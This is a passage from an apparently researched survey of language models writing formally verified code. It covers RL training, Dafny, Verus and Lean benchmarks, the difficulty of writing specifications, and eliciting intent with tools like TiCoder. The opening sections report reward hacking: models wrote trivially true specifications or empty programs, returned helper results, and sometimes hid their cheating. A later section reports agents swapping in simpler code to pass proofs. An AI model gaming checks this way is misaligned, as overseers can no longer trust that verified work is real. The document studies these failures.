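Reinforcement learning makes the same weakness more serious. The pipelines above train a model to copy work that the verifier accepted, whereas reinforcement learning uses the verifier's verdict as a score and trains the model to produce whatever scores well.

*Re:Form* (2025) used this method to teach models to write Dafny specifications for existing code. A model earned one reward if its specification compiled and another if Dafny could prove that the code met it. The model soon exploited the second reward by writing weak specifications that were trivially true.

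This happens because the training method samples a group of answers to the same task and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model writes eight specifications for a function. Seven are ambitious, and Dafny can't prove them, so they score 0. The eighth requires almost nothing of the function and scores 1. The average is 1/8, so the nearly empty specification is about 2.6 standard deviations above average and each ambitious one is about 0.4 below. Training then makes nearly empty specifications more likely and ambitious ones less likely, even if some of the seven were correct and lacked only a loop invariant.

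Giving the model a fixed specification removes this option, but others remain. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) rewarded a model for writing Dafny programs that met given specifications. Where the specification was weak, the model wrote programs that returned a constant or did nothing. It also drifted towards standard templates that compiled but didn't verify, because the scoring gave partial credit for compiling.

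In other tasks, the specification included a helper function that computed the right answer, and the model just returned the helper's result. The program was correct but didn't contain the algorithm the model was supposed to practise writing. ATLAS's published palindrome example allows the same shortcut. Its postcondition requires the result to equal `isStringPalindrome(s)`, and in current versions of Dafny a program may call that function directly. Marking the function as "ghost", meaning for use only in proofs, would prevent this.

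*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* concludes that the verifier worked correctly and the specifications were at fault. It proposes removing training tasks whose specifications are trivial, reveal the answer or misstate the task. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) instead audits each program the model submits, and the audit can overrule the verifier. The paper cites earlier evidence that models can learn to hide their cheating, so the audit examines the program rather than the record of the model's work. An audit like this needs a rule for what counts as cheating, and the helper function shows how hard that rule is to write, because a programmer who found a function that already gave the right answer would probably call it too.

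## How far general models get without specialised data

If general models can already write proofs, the shortage of verified code matters less. Since 2025, several teams have tested commercial models on verification tasks without training them further. The models' developers disclose little about the training data, which may have included some verified code, either human-written or synthetic.

### The vericoding benchmark

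*A benchmark for vericoding*, published in September 2025, contains 12,504 formal specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Some came from existing verification benchmarks. Language models wrote others from Python exercises and the documentation of NumPy, a numerical library. They also translated tasks between the three languages. Of the total, 10,868 passed quality checks.

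Each model received a specification and had to write the code and the proof. If the verifier rejected them, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to five times (ten on the hardest group). The headline success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, but these count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. Among individual models, Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Dafny (67.5%), and GPT-5 did best in Verus (30.9%) and Lean (17.9%).

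The three languages also had different mixes of tasks. Comparing tasks from the same source removes some of that difference, and Dafny is still far ahead.

| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiedCogen (Rust programs) | 96% | 78% | 44% |
| HumanEval (short exercises) | 93% | 26% | 8% |
| VERINA (short exercises) | 87% | 47% | 25% |
| NumPy documentation, larger set | 78% | 56% | 8% |
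| DafnyBench | 72% | 35% | 34% |
| BigNum (arithmetic on large numbers) | 48% | 5% | 13% |

(Share of tasks solved by at least one of the nine models.)

The paper suggests that Verus is harder because it is newer and because its proofs must deal with machine arithmetic, where numbers can overflow. It attributes the low Lean scores mostly to models having learned Lean from mathematics. The larger NumPy set also uses a new Lean feature for reasoning about programs, which models had rarely seen. But the translations were imperfect, so even tasks in the same row can differ in difficulty. *AlgoVeri* (2026) offers a more closely matched set of classical algorithms in all three languages. It describes the main obstacle as syntax in Dafny and Verus, and finding a proof in Lean.

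The benchmark's paper also reports that success at "pure Dafny verification" rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. These figures are for the original DafnyBench, where only the proof annotations are missing. Claude 3 Opus alone scored the 68%, while the 96% combines the results of several models. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%, so the gain between single models was 21 percentage points. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* notes that DafnyBench doesn't fully test whether a model can repair a specification or build a proof across a repository.

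Adding a plain-language description of the task made no statistically significant difference. The team tested this only on the VERINA tasks, where the combined Dafny score fell from 87.3% to 86.6% and the Verus score from 46.8% to 37.8%. The models already had a formal specification that defined what counted as correct, so the test didn't measure how useful descriptions are for writing a specification.

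A successful answer doesn't always solve the intended problem. The team inspected five successful answers for each language and source, and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Most of the tasks also need fewer than 100 lines of code.

### The same tasks with more attempts

Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the Lean tasks, all from the three sources with the most reliable specifications. People wrote these specifications, although models translated just over half of them into Lean. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks in roughly the original set-up, with reasoning switched off. GPT-5 solved 22.5% of the same tasks in the 2025 study, which makes progress look very slow.

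Yao then let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, see its earlier attempts, and search mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics. With these changes, it solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty. Yao made the changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. But the model was the same, so missing training data can't explain most of its earlier failures.

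GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of the 62 BigNum tasks after twenty calls, 42 after thirty and 54 after fifty, so stopping early would have understated its ability. The ten-call runs cost about $65 for all 423 tasks, or 15 cents each, not counting the charge for rereading earlier turns. The fifty-call runs used twice as many tokens per task, which suggests about 30 cents each.

Scores on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks curated at the University of California, Berkeley, depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.4 reached 96.3% in Yao's fifty-call test. *P³* (2026) reports 59.3% for Gemini 3 Pro working as an ordinary agent with Lean tools, and 72.0% when the agent had to sketch the program and the proof together before writing either. Both tests supplied the formal specification, although VERINA can also test models on writing their own.

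### Errors in CLEVER

CLEVER is a Lean benchmark of 161 short problems adapted from HumanEval. For each problem, a model must first turn a plain-language description into a specification and prove it equivalent to one written by a person. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the human-written specification. When CLEVER came out in 2025, the best systems completed all these steps for one problem.

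In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer agents on the benchmark, giving them Lean search tools and general advice on Lean proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59 problems, GPT-5.4 completed 56, and Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, completed 35.

Flaws in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. The audit found that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's team reviewed and accepted every finding. Fifteen used "P and Q" where they needed "if P, then Q". For example, a specification might be meant to require that if a list is non-empty, the result is its largest element. With "and" in place of "if", it requires every list to be non-empty, which no program can ensure. Two other problems depended on unsolved questions in mathematics, one of them the Collatz conjecture.

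The human-written specification was sound and the task was feasible for 78 problems. GPT-5.4 wrote and proved a correct program for 92% of these, Claude for 90% and Kimi for 68%. Claude also proved 34 programs correct against flawed specifications, out of 104 successful proofs in total. The vericoding benchmark's Lean HumanEval tasks come from CLEVER, so flawed specifications probably account for part of the 8% in that row.

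A model may also have seen a public benchmark's answers in training. HumanEval's Python solutions have been online since 2021. Leaked proofs are less likely to explain the results on real systems, where researchers have checked for them.

### Proofs for real systems

The experts who built the Rust systems in VeruSAGE-Bench wrote the code and specifications. In the normal version, the model can also use the statements of their helper lemmas, but not the proofs. Yang and colleagues found that, with a general coding agent and no human help, o4-mini completed 17% of the proof tasks, GPT-5 50%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 94%.

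Yang and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence that a shortage of examples no longer stops the best models. There is very little public Verus code, and one of the systems, the operating system Atmosphere, was not public when testing began. Opus 4.5 still proved 93% of its tasks. The typical overlap in proof lines between Sonnet 4.5's proofs and the human ones was only 6.5%. Models also finished 33 proofs that the human experts on an operating-system project had not yet completed.

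Opus 4.5 averaged 15 minutes and $13.65 per task. Without the experts' lemma statements, it had to work out how to break up each proof. Its success rate on the 460 tasks where the experts had used lemmas fell from 92% to 87%, at an average cost of $52 per task. On the Kubernetes controller, the hardest project, it proved 41% of these tasks at $96 each. One failed controller task cost more than $500.

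*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on whole repositories. It used 43 small Lean projects based on existing software, 30 from Python libraries and the rest from verified code in Dafny, Verus or Coq. Models helped draft or translate the 2,705 specifications, and people reviewed them all. The agent received the specifications and a list of functions, and had 90 minutes to write all the code and proofs.

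GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. Every agent failed on ten projects, even in a second version of the test that supplied the code. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Its failures clustered in particular projects, where several specifications depended on the same missing invariant.

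At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 completed only two projects. With more computation and no change to its training, it completed 27. The projects were also small for repositories. In a typical one, GPT-5.5 wrote 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof.

Agents sometimes made a proof easier by writing simpler code. Ye and colleagues found five runs in which an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a less efficient one of its own. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those runs, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. The replacements were correct because the specifications did not cover speed.

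| Test | Who wrote the specifications | What the model received besides them | Best single result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding benchmark, Lean | People and models | Error messages | 18% | Five attempts, ten on BigNum |
| Yao's 423 Lean tasks | People, with some translation by models | Error messages, library search | 95% | About $0.30 per task |
| CLEVER, sound problems | People | Lean tools and general advice | 92% | One attempt |
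| VeruSAGE-Bench | The systems' developers | Code, lemma statements, Verus | 94% | $13.65 per task |
| VeruSAGE-Bench without lemmas | The systems' developers | Code, Verus | 87% | $52 per task |
| Vero | Models and people, with human review | Function signatures, Lean | 27 of 43 projects | 90 minutes per project |

Outside benchmarks, agents have already worked on complete systems such as lean-zip and TLA-RS, though lean-zip's archive parser had no theorem.

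### Does skill at mathematics carry over?

Several companies are building AI systems that prove mathematical theorems, partly in the hope that the same skill will work on software. In both fields, a model writes a formal proof and a program checks it. *A benchmark for vericoding* draws on this analogy, citing AI's rapid progress on olympiad problems as a reason for optimism.

Sceptics reply that software proofs are different in kind from mathematical ones. A mathematical theorem is usually short but may need a deep idea, whereas a theorem about software can involve definitions from an entire codebase even though each step of its proof is elementary. Mathematicians share large libraries, but most software theorems are about one particular program. A software proof may also need redoing whenever the code or its specification changes, while a mathematical result needs proving only once. One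 case that counts against the sceptics is a recent machine-checked proof about sphere packing, or how densely equal balls can fill a space. It ran to hundreds of thousands of lines, so it probably involved the same problems of scale.

The hardest software proofs also require deep reasoning. Yang and colleagues attribute Opus 4.5's failures on the Kubernetes controller to inductive invariants. A statement may be true at every moment of a system's life and still be impossible to prove by induction, because its being true before a step doesn't guarantee that it is true afterwards. The prover has to invent a stronger statement that does carry over from one step to the next, as mathematicians often do. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared agents on the same specifications. Other runs that wrote both code and proof succeeded 84% of the time where GPT-5.5 had needed no helper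 lemma, but 51% of the time where it had needed a chain of four or more.

The evidence on whether size makes tasks harder is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that larger VeruSAGE-Bench tasks were harder for all four models they checked. In *Vero*, however, specifications that referred to another module were hardly more likely to fail. Agents had more trouble with specifications that relied on supplied definitions or called the same function repeatedly.

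The sceptics have a stronger case about libraries. Yang and colleagues count hundreds of lemmas in Verus's standard library, compared with hundreds of thousands in mathlib. Agents that completed a *Vero* project mostly built their own library, and typically over 70% of the proof text was in helper lemmas. Still, mathlib may be of some use for software. In Yao's ten-call test, GPT-5.4 searched it about five times for every answer it submitted, though Yao didn't measure how much the searches helped.

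The objection that proofs must be redone is mainly about cost. Yang and colleagues doubt that developers will pay tens or hundreds of dollars to verify a function every time they edit it. *Vero* leaves maintenance to future work, and none of the other tests here measures it.

Sosso and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, a preliminary test on CLEVER and VERINA that supplied both the specification and the code. General agents built on Claude Code did best, and Aristotle, a system known for solving olympiad problems, came close. Specialised models that write a whole proof in one go did much worse. Aristotle's result suggests that mathematical skill carries over to short programs. There is no comparable test for large systems, and a convincing one would need two versions of a model that differ only in how much mathematics they learned.

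### Where data is still short

Cheaper and open models still have the most to gain from specialised data. With the same fifty calls, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of Yao's tasks, GPT-5.4-mini 57% and Gemini 3 Flash 38%. The open model Qwen3.5 proved 25% of VeruSAGE-Bench with a general agent and 45% with one designed for Verus. Yao's other open models scored below 5%, but they were tested only in the old set-up without reasoning, so those scores are weak evidence of what they can do. Training on synthetic proofs brought VeruSyn's small model close to Sonnet 4.5 at a fraction of the cost. An organisation that can't send its code to an outside company may have to use an open model.

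The strongest models handle rare languages better than the small amount of existing code would suggest. Weaker models still struggle with basic syntax. With the Verus-specific agent, o4-mini averaged 7.8 syntax errors per task, while Sonnet 4.5 made syntax errors in only a tenth of its tasks. Even strong models may have trouble with new features, as the low NumPy scores in Lean suggest, though nobody has repeated that test in Yao's improved set-up. These benchmarks also leave out F*, Isabelle and Frama-C.

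The scarcest examples for large systems are those that show how experts divide up the work. Opus 4.5 did well when developers had already written a specification for each function and stated the lemmas. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models can break a project-wide goal into the right specifications for its functions. *Vero* leaves out most concurrent software, in which several processes run at once and can interfere with each other.

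More proofs would not supply the specifications. People wrote or reviewed most of the specifications used in the high-scoring tests, and nearly all the tests began after they were finished. CLEVER's specifications described single functions from short exercises, yet half of them were wrong.

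## Why most software has no formal specification

Most software has no formal specification. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds, a scientist at the research company Galois, argues that outside a few domains there is no precise and coherent specification to write down. Galois verifies software for Amazon and US defence agencies, so this argument comes from a supporter of formal verification.

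Dodds distinguishes difficult work from work that is merely expensive. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would cost an enormous amount, but CompCert has already shown how to do it. Even a team with unlimited money, however, would not know what to prove about the web browser Chrome.

### A compiler and a browser

In Dodds's experience, the most useful formal specifications tend to have five characteristics. The table applies them to a compiler and a web browser.

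| Characteristic | Compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematically clean | The compiled program may do only what the source program allows | Layout, scripts, fonts, video and networking each need a theory of their own |
| Easy to reason about | A programmer can think about the source code and ignore the machine code | No short statement predicts what a given page will do |
| Encapsulated (a clear line between inside and outside) | One program goes in and another comes out | Websites, extensions, the operating system and the user all interact with it |
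| Broadly agreed upon | Programmers and compiler writers mostly accept the language standard | Users, websites and advertisers want different things, for example about tracking |
| Stable under change | A better optimiser leaves the specification as it was | New features keep changing what the browser should do |

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) fit these criteria well, and they are the best-known successes of formal verification. *L23 PLSE Research*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, lists a browser's lack of a simple specification and its millions of lines of code among the obstacles to verifying it.

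Even a compiler is harder to specify than the table suggests. Ambrose, Robinson and colleagues point out in *Topological Differential Testing* (2020) that verifying a parser for the 2011 version of C is not a well-defined problem, because the prose standard is ambiguous. Dodds reports in *Proofs in the Wild* (2024) that Cerberus, an accurate formal model of C, took several person-years of building, testing and discussion.

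Whether a system can be specified therefore depends partly on how much work people have already done. Dodds accepts this and credits half a century of research for the specifications that exist today. His stronger claim, that for most systems nobody can write a coherent specification, is a conjecture based on experience. His main evidence is a project that tried to specify PDF.

### The attempt to specify PDF

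*Proofs in the Wild* ranks systems by how hard they are to specify. Cryptographic algorithms and operating systems are the easiest, and Dodds finds industrial examples only at those two levels. Document formats come next, and nuclear reactor controllers, web browsers and conversational AI are harder still.

PDF ought to be one of the easier formats to specify, since it has a well-maintained international standard, dozens of viewers and a vast supply of example files. It was a major test case for SafeDocs, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. An earlier DARPA programme had found that parsers, which turn incoming files into data a program can use, account for a significant share of software vulnerabilities. Under the plan described in DARPA's *SafeDocuments (SafeDocs) Program* (2025), researchers would model each format precisely, then generate verified parsers from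 the model. The PDF Association, the format's industry body, explains that this approach treats the valid inputs as a formal language that the parser has to recognise. That requires a clear definition of which files are valid.

Galois built a language called DaeDaLus for writing such models. Its paper *Building DaeDaLus and ICARUS* reports that after about a year the team's tools had uncovered seven new issues in the PDF standard. Another Galois paper, *Room for Disagreement*, describes an ambiguity that had been in the standard since its first version in 1993. A PDF can store a small image directly in a page's content and give its width as either `Width` or the abbreviation `W`. The standard, 1,000 pages of English, did not say which to use if a file contained both with different values. Galois made a test file with eight images, most of which had conflicts of this kind, and six prominent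 viewers displayed it in very different ways.

Several rules would have removed the ambiguity. Viewers could reject such files, use whichever value came last, or always prefer one form of the name. All of these rules are precise, and logic alone was not enough to choose between them, just as it was not enough to settle what should happen to the leftover cells in `CopyArray`. A PDF Association working group chose to prefer the abbreviation.

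Files that break the standard caused a larger problem. People tend to blame the viewer when a document won't open, so every viewer tries to repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Ambrose and colleagues ran five parsers on the PDFs in Govdocs1, a large public collection of documents, and counted any error message or warning as a rejection. A strict validator accepted 21% of the files, while the other four parsers accepted between 95% and 99%. Agreement among those four doesn't show that a file complies, because they may all tolerate the same faults. *Looking for non-compliant documents using error messages from multiple parsers* (Robinson, 2020) adds that both parsers and format specifications contain bugs, so acceptance by one parser is not reliable evidence of compliance.

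Experts could still identify clear cases. *Statistical detection of format dialects using the weighted Dowker complex* (Robinson, Li and colleagues, 2022) used 100,001 good and 100,001 bad PDFs that SafeDocs evaluators had selected by hand. Because the evaluators selected the files, and wrote some of the bad ones themselves, the collection does not show how many ordinary files are clear cases. Dodds says that most PDFs in a large sample are neither known to be good nor known to be bad.

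After several years, Galois had a formal specification of PDF that didn't match what existing viewers do. It also didn't express an agreed view of what they should do, and Dodds saw no clear way to reach one.

The work still had practical value. Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues (2024) report in *Daedalus* that a red team, a group that deliberately looks for weaknesses, examined several PDF parsers and found defects in all but the reference parser that Galois built with the PDF Association. DARPA later provided $1.3 million in seed money for work on the standard itself, according to the PDF Association's *SafeDocs Phase 3*.

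These successes are compatible with Dodds's argument. A parser can be free of defects by its own definition of PDF even if other viewers define the format differently. An organisation that can refuse files can adopt a strict definition for internal use. Galois gives the example of a version of PDF without JavaScript. A company that makes a viewer for the general public would lose users if it did the same.

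### What designers have instead

Most systems have several informal specifications that conflict. When Dodds asks clients for a specification, they may offer two presentation slides or a 7,000-page requirements document. If his team finds that the system doesn't match the document, the client may say that the difference doesn't matter, or that the requirement changed six months ago. A mismatch therefore doesn't show whether the program or the document is wrong.

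For an old system, the code may be the only record of what the program should do. The code is precise, but using it as the specification would be useless, because a proof would only show that the program matches itself.

Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* says concrete test cases are the most common specifications in engineering practice. The newsletter *Computer Things* counts a test as a specification only if it changes exactly when the requirements change. By that rule, "the largest of 1, 3 and 2 is 3" is a specification, but a test that breaks whenever a programmer reorganises the code's internals is not. Even a test that qualifies can leave some behaviour unspecified. A test of `CopyArray` that copies four cells into a target of ten would probably check those four cells and ignore the other six.

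Specialists disagree even about what "specification" means. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a seminar held in September 2025. Some participants thought a specification was a description of a system's expected behaviour, such as the contract for a function. Others thought almost anything produced in software development could be one, including the code. One working group suggested that when a user builds a program by chatting with a model, the specification is the history of prompts and feedback up to when the user accepts the result.

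Writing a formal specification with an expert soon raises questions that nobody has considered. Dodds describes asking a client whether a specification should allow some behaviour and hearing that the client had never thought about that situation. Answering requires an overall view of the system, which engineers typically don't have and don't need for their daily work. Researchers have developed ways to draw out such answers, but someone still has to decide what the specification should allow.

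Developers also have economic reasons to do without a specification. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* explains that a few tests will probably find a few bugs straight away, whereas a proof project delivers little until someone proves the main theorem. That theorem can be a thousand lines long, and the client probably can't understand it. Many developers have already accepted the cost of some bugs and would rather spend the money on other things. Cheaper AI-written proofs would change this calculation. Dodds expects people would then quickly verify every compiler and microkernel, and get stuck on everything else.

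### Four kinds of security property

A security proof can cover a few things that must never happen, without a specification of everything the program does. Some of these things need much less human input than others.

Memory safety means that a program must not read or write memory it isn't allowed to use, and this rule is the same for every program. Rust's compiler enforces it automatically, except in code that the programmer marks as unsafe, so nobody has to say what they want the program to do. But a memory-safe program can still show one customer's invoices to another.

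For cryptography, a published standard usually supplies the specification, so a person has to choose the standard but doesn't have to invent the mathematics. Tomb (2017) lists such standards among the reasons cryptographic code is practical to verify, along with the code's short length, small, fixed input and output sizes, and limited running time. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022) reports that Galois verified several cryptographic systems for industry in five years.

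An encryption standard specifies the output for each key and message. It typically doesn't specify how long the calculation may take, and an attacker can sometimes work out a key from the timing. It also can't prevent misuse, such as an application storing its key in a public file. According to Galois, the proofs of AWS LibCrypto, Amazon's cryptographic library, come with a page of 30 or 40 caveats about what they mean. Message formats have standards too, but these can leave important questions unanswered, as the PDF standard does.

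Other properties depend on what the owner wants. A rule for access to medical records can be very short:

for every user u and record r, if the program shows r to u, then allowed(u, r)

The hard part is defining "allowed". The hospital has to decide whether a doctor may read the records of a former patient, or of a colleague's patient in an emergency. No standard or verifier can settle this for the hospital, and its staff may disagree. Even with a complete definition, software proven to follow it would not stop a doctor from selling records she is allowed to read, or a thief from logging in with her password.

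Some security properties compare different runs of a program. The main example is noninterference, which means that equal public inputs give equal public outputs, whatever the secrets. If P(l, h) is the program's public output for public input l and secret input h, then noninterference requires that

P(l, h₁) = P(l, h₂) for all l, h₁ and h₂

Checking noninterference requires comparing a program's outputs for different secrets, so one run isn't enough. Such properties of sets of runs are called hyperproperties. An ordinary verifier can check noninterference by treating two copies of the program as one larger program. The copies have separate variables and the same public input, and the postcondition is that their public outputs are equal.

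Suppose a program uses `CopyArray` to put a four-cell message into a ten-cell buffer and then sends the whole buffer. The message is public and the buffer's old contents are secret. If the function leaves the other six cells unchanged, two runs with the same message but different old contents in those cells will send different data, which violates noninterference. If it fills them with zeros, or any other fixed value, both runs send the same data. Checking noninterference would reveal the leak even if nobody had thought about the leftover cells.

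Someone would still have to label the buffer's old contents secret. That label would make the check reject correct code when a program is supposed to update the start of a longer record and keep the rest.

Strict noninterference also forbids some disclosures that a program needs to make. A login page's reply must depend on the stored password, so it reveals whether a guess was right. The owner has to decide which disclosures are acceptable. The definition also ignores timing unless somebody counts running time as part of the program's output.

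A large-scale example is the requirement that an operating system must not let data flow from a high security level to a low one. According to Dodds, researchers usually label data with security levels, model each of the system's operations in logic, and prove that none of them breaks the rule. They still have to decide what users might do and whether to model the hardware's behaviour.

All four kinds of proof rely on assumptions about the program's environment that may be false. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, gives a simplified example from aviation, the crash of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in 1993. Reverse thrust, which helps a plane slow down after landing, should be disabled exactly when the plane is in the air. The software couldn't detect this directly, so its specification required disabling reverse thrust exactly when the wheels weren't turning. This works only if the wheels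 turn exactly when the plane is on the ground, but on a wet runway they may not turn after landing. Software could therefore meet the specification and still prevent the plane from braking. An attacker may also deliberately create conditions in which an assumption fails.

### Can programs share properties?

A library of ready-made security properties might save owners some of this work, but some researchers in secure program synthesis think the idea is misleading. They argue that a property describes the observable behaviour of a particular program, so nobody can write it independently of that program.

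Some specifications apply to many programs, including those for memory safety, cryptographic standards and noninterference. The sceptics accept that some hyperproperties make sense across many programs, but consider them hard to formalise usefully. Some specifications can also be reused between similar programs. In Chechik and colleagues' report, Yi Li describes tools that help write the specification of a new smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, by reusing the specifications of similar contracts.

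Much of the disagreement comes from treating a formula and its connection to a program as one thing. A library could contain the rule for medical records but not the hospital's definition of "allowed", and the formula for noninterference but not the labels marking which data is secret. An encryption standard is easier to connect to a program, because a programmer only has to identify which input is the key and which is the message. Memory safety needs no such information. Libraries therefore help least with the properties that require the most decisions from the owner, and for those properties the sceptics are largely right.

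### Are partial specifications enough?

Dodds's argument is mainly about complete specifications, which many owners don't need. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* gives the example of someone who asks a model for a web page that converts miles to kilometers, without specifying whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. If that person is happy with whatever the model produces, the request was precise enough.

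The sets A(x) of allowed outcomes, defined earlier, make this idea exact. Let I(x) be the set of outcomes that the owner would accept for input x. The specification is sufficient if

A(x) ⊆ I(x) for every permitted input x

so that every outcome it allows is one the owner would accept. A specification can be weak, in the sense of allowing several outcomes, and still be sufficient. The practical problem is that nobody has a list of I(x), and owners may not know that an outcome is unacceptable until they see it.

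Brooker (2026) recommends developing a specification in stages, with people extending it and resolving conflicts between requirements. This works well for features that users notice, because they will complain when something is wrong. Ordinary use may never reveal a security flaw, so the owner may not learn that the specification needs fixing.

The researchers who doubt that properties can be reused also reject the distinction between security and correctness. They argue that attackers combine small unintended behaviours that seem harmless on their own, so a program has to be correct to be secure. The FFmpeg flaw described earlier supports this argument, since it began as a mistake that was not yet a vulnerability.

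This view leaves open what a program has to be correct about. Jackson had the password `sergeantpepper1967`, but the password software silently ignored everything after the first eight characters, so "sergeant" was enough. If its developers intended that limit, the software was correct by their specification but insecure for a user who didn't know about it. Nobody has a complete specification for a browser, so "correct" isn't well defined for one.

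Proving that software meets a partial specification can't rule out every attack, but the proven properties hold for every input, including those an attacker chooses. Suppose all communication between a browser's tabs passes through one small component, and a proof shows that this component never gives one site's cookies to another. An attacker who finds a bug in the page layout code still can't use that component to steal another site's cookies. If the layout code has no other way to reach those cookies, protecting them from the bug doesn't require a specification of page layout.

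## Drawing specifications out of designers

A programmer asked to "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could return [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that appears more than once. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses this request to illustrate the intent gap, the difference between what a person wants from a program and what the program does. A language model typically writes the first version without asking, so someone who wanted the second gets a program that runs without errors and looks right but returns the wrong list.

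Specification elicitation means getting the information that a formal specification needs from people, through questions, examples or documents. The difficulty is finding questions that people can answer correctly and whose answers settle part of the specification. For example, a person who could never write the formal specification can usually say at once, when shown two lists, which one they meant.

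### Questions about examples

TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft, looks for inputs for which candidate programs give different results and asks the user about them. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version.

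1. The user describes a function in plain language and gives its name and inputs.
2. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests, each of which pairs an input with a proposed output. The benchmark experiments used 100 programs and 50 tests per problem.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
4. The user says whether the proposed output is right. The possible answers are yes, no and "undefined", which means that the function isn't supposed to handle that input. The square root of −4 is an example.
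5. After a yes, TiCoder discards the candidates that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. After "undefined", it discards nothing.
6. The loop repeats up to a set number of questions. The user then receives the approved tests and the remaining candidates, with those that pass the most tests first.

For the duplicates request, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 2, 3, 4]. A yes rules out programs that remove every copy of a repeated number. But a program that keeps the first copy of each number and a program that also sorts the result both pass this test. The input [3, 1, 3] separates them, because the first returns [3, 1] and the second returns [1, 3].

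To measure how evenly a test divides the candidates, TiCoder divides the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger one. Information theory gives a similar ranking. As an illustration, suppose that exactly one of eight candidates is right, that all eight are equally likely, and that a test splits them 5 to 3. The answer then provides, on average,

−(5/8) log₂(5/8) − (3/8) log₂(3/8) ≈ 0.95 bits

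of information. An even split would provide 1 bit, and a 7-to-1 split only about 0.54. Identifying one candidate in eight takes 3 bits, so it needs at least three yes-or-no questions on average, however well TiCoder chooses them.

Real candidates, however, usually come from the same model and may share a misreading. If every candidate for `CopyArray` leaves the extra cells of the target unchanged, no test on those cells can distinguish between the candidates, so TiCoder won't ask about them. The method can therefore miss an ambiguity that the model resolves the same way every time, even if that way is wrong. Lahiri adds that sampling enough candidates becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

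### The TiCoder user study

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. (In a later article, Lahiri calls them all professional developers.) Each programmer did three short Python tasks from MBPP, a benchmark for entry-level programmers. Each task came with four faulty programs from GPT-3.5 and one correct program. Participants had to say whether any of the five was correct and, if so, which one.

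Each participant did one task with no help, one with a version of TiCoder that asked yes-or-no questions about two tests, and one with a version that asked them to supply the right output for the same tests. On average, participants' judgements were correct 40% of the time without help, 84% with the yes-or-no questions, and 64% when they supplied outputs, though the 64% was not significantly different from the result without help. They reported much less mental effort with either version than without help, and took no longer.

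Each of these percentages rests on only about 15 judgements. Some of the gain probably came from having fewer programs to read, since correct answers removed one or two of the five. The researchers also explained each task until the participant understood it, to imitate a user who knows exactly what the program should do. The study therefore shows that questions about examples help people choose a program that matches a known intention, but not that such questions help people discover what they want.

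The wording of one question made a large difference. Participants had to find the smallest number missing from the sorted list [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the model's proposed answer, 0, correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply their own answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that the first group might also have approved 3 if the model had proposed it.

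A wrong answer discards every correct program. If a user answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of making no mistakes is about 77% over five questions and about 36% over twenty. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question.

For larger tests, the researchers simulated the user's answers with the benchmark's own solution, so the answers were always correct. Lahiri and colleagues report that in the 2022 version, one simulated answer raised the share of MBPP problems that OpenAI's Codex solved from 48% to 70%, and up to five answers raised it to 85%. In the 2024 version, GPT-4's share rose from 67% to 82% after one yes-or-no answer, but only to 84% after five. These figures are upper bounds for real users.

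No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with people. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* still lists as future work a basic comparison between asking developers a few targeted questions and asking them to approve every test, weighing the interruptions against the remaining errors.

### From single examples to full specifications

Answers about examples are a very small specification. Lahiri places them at one end of a range, with complete descriptions from which a tool can generate the program at the other. The table lists the four levels and what the user must do at each.

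| Level | Example | What it covers | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | Only the inputs tested | Judging one result at a time |
| Code contracts | An assertion in Python that every number in the result occurs once in the input | Every run, while the check is switched on | Reading a general rule, and a slower program |
| Logical contracts | The same rule as a postcondition in Dafny | Every allowed input | Reading logic, and getting a proof |
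| Domain-specific languages | A full description of a network message format | Everything the language can describe | Learning a special language, if one exists for the task |

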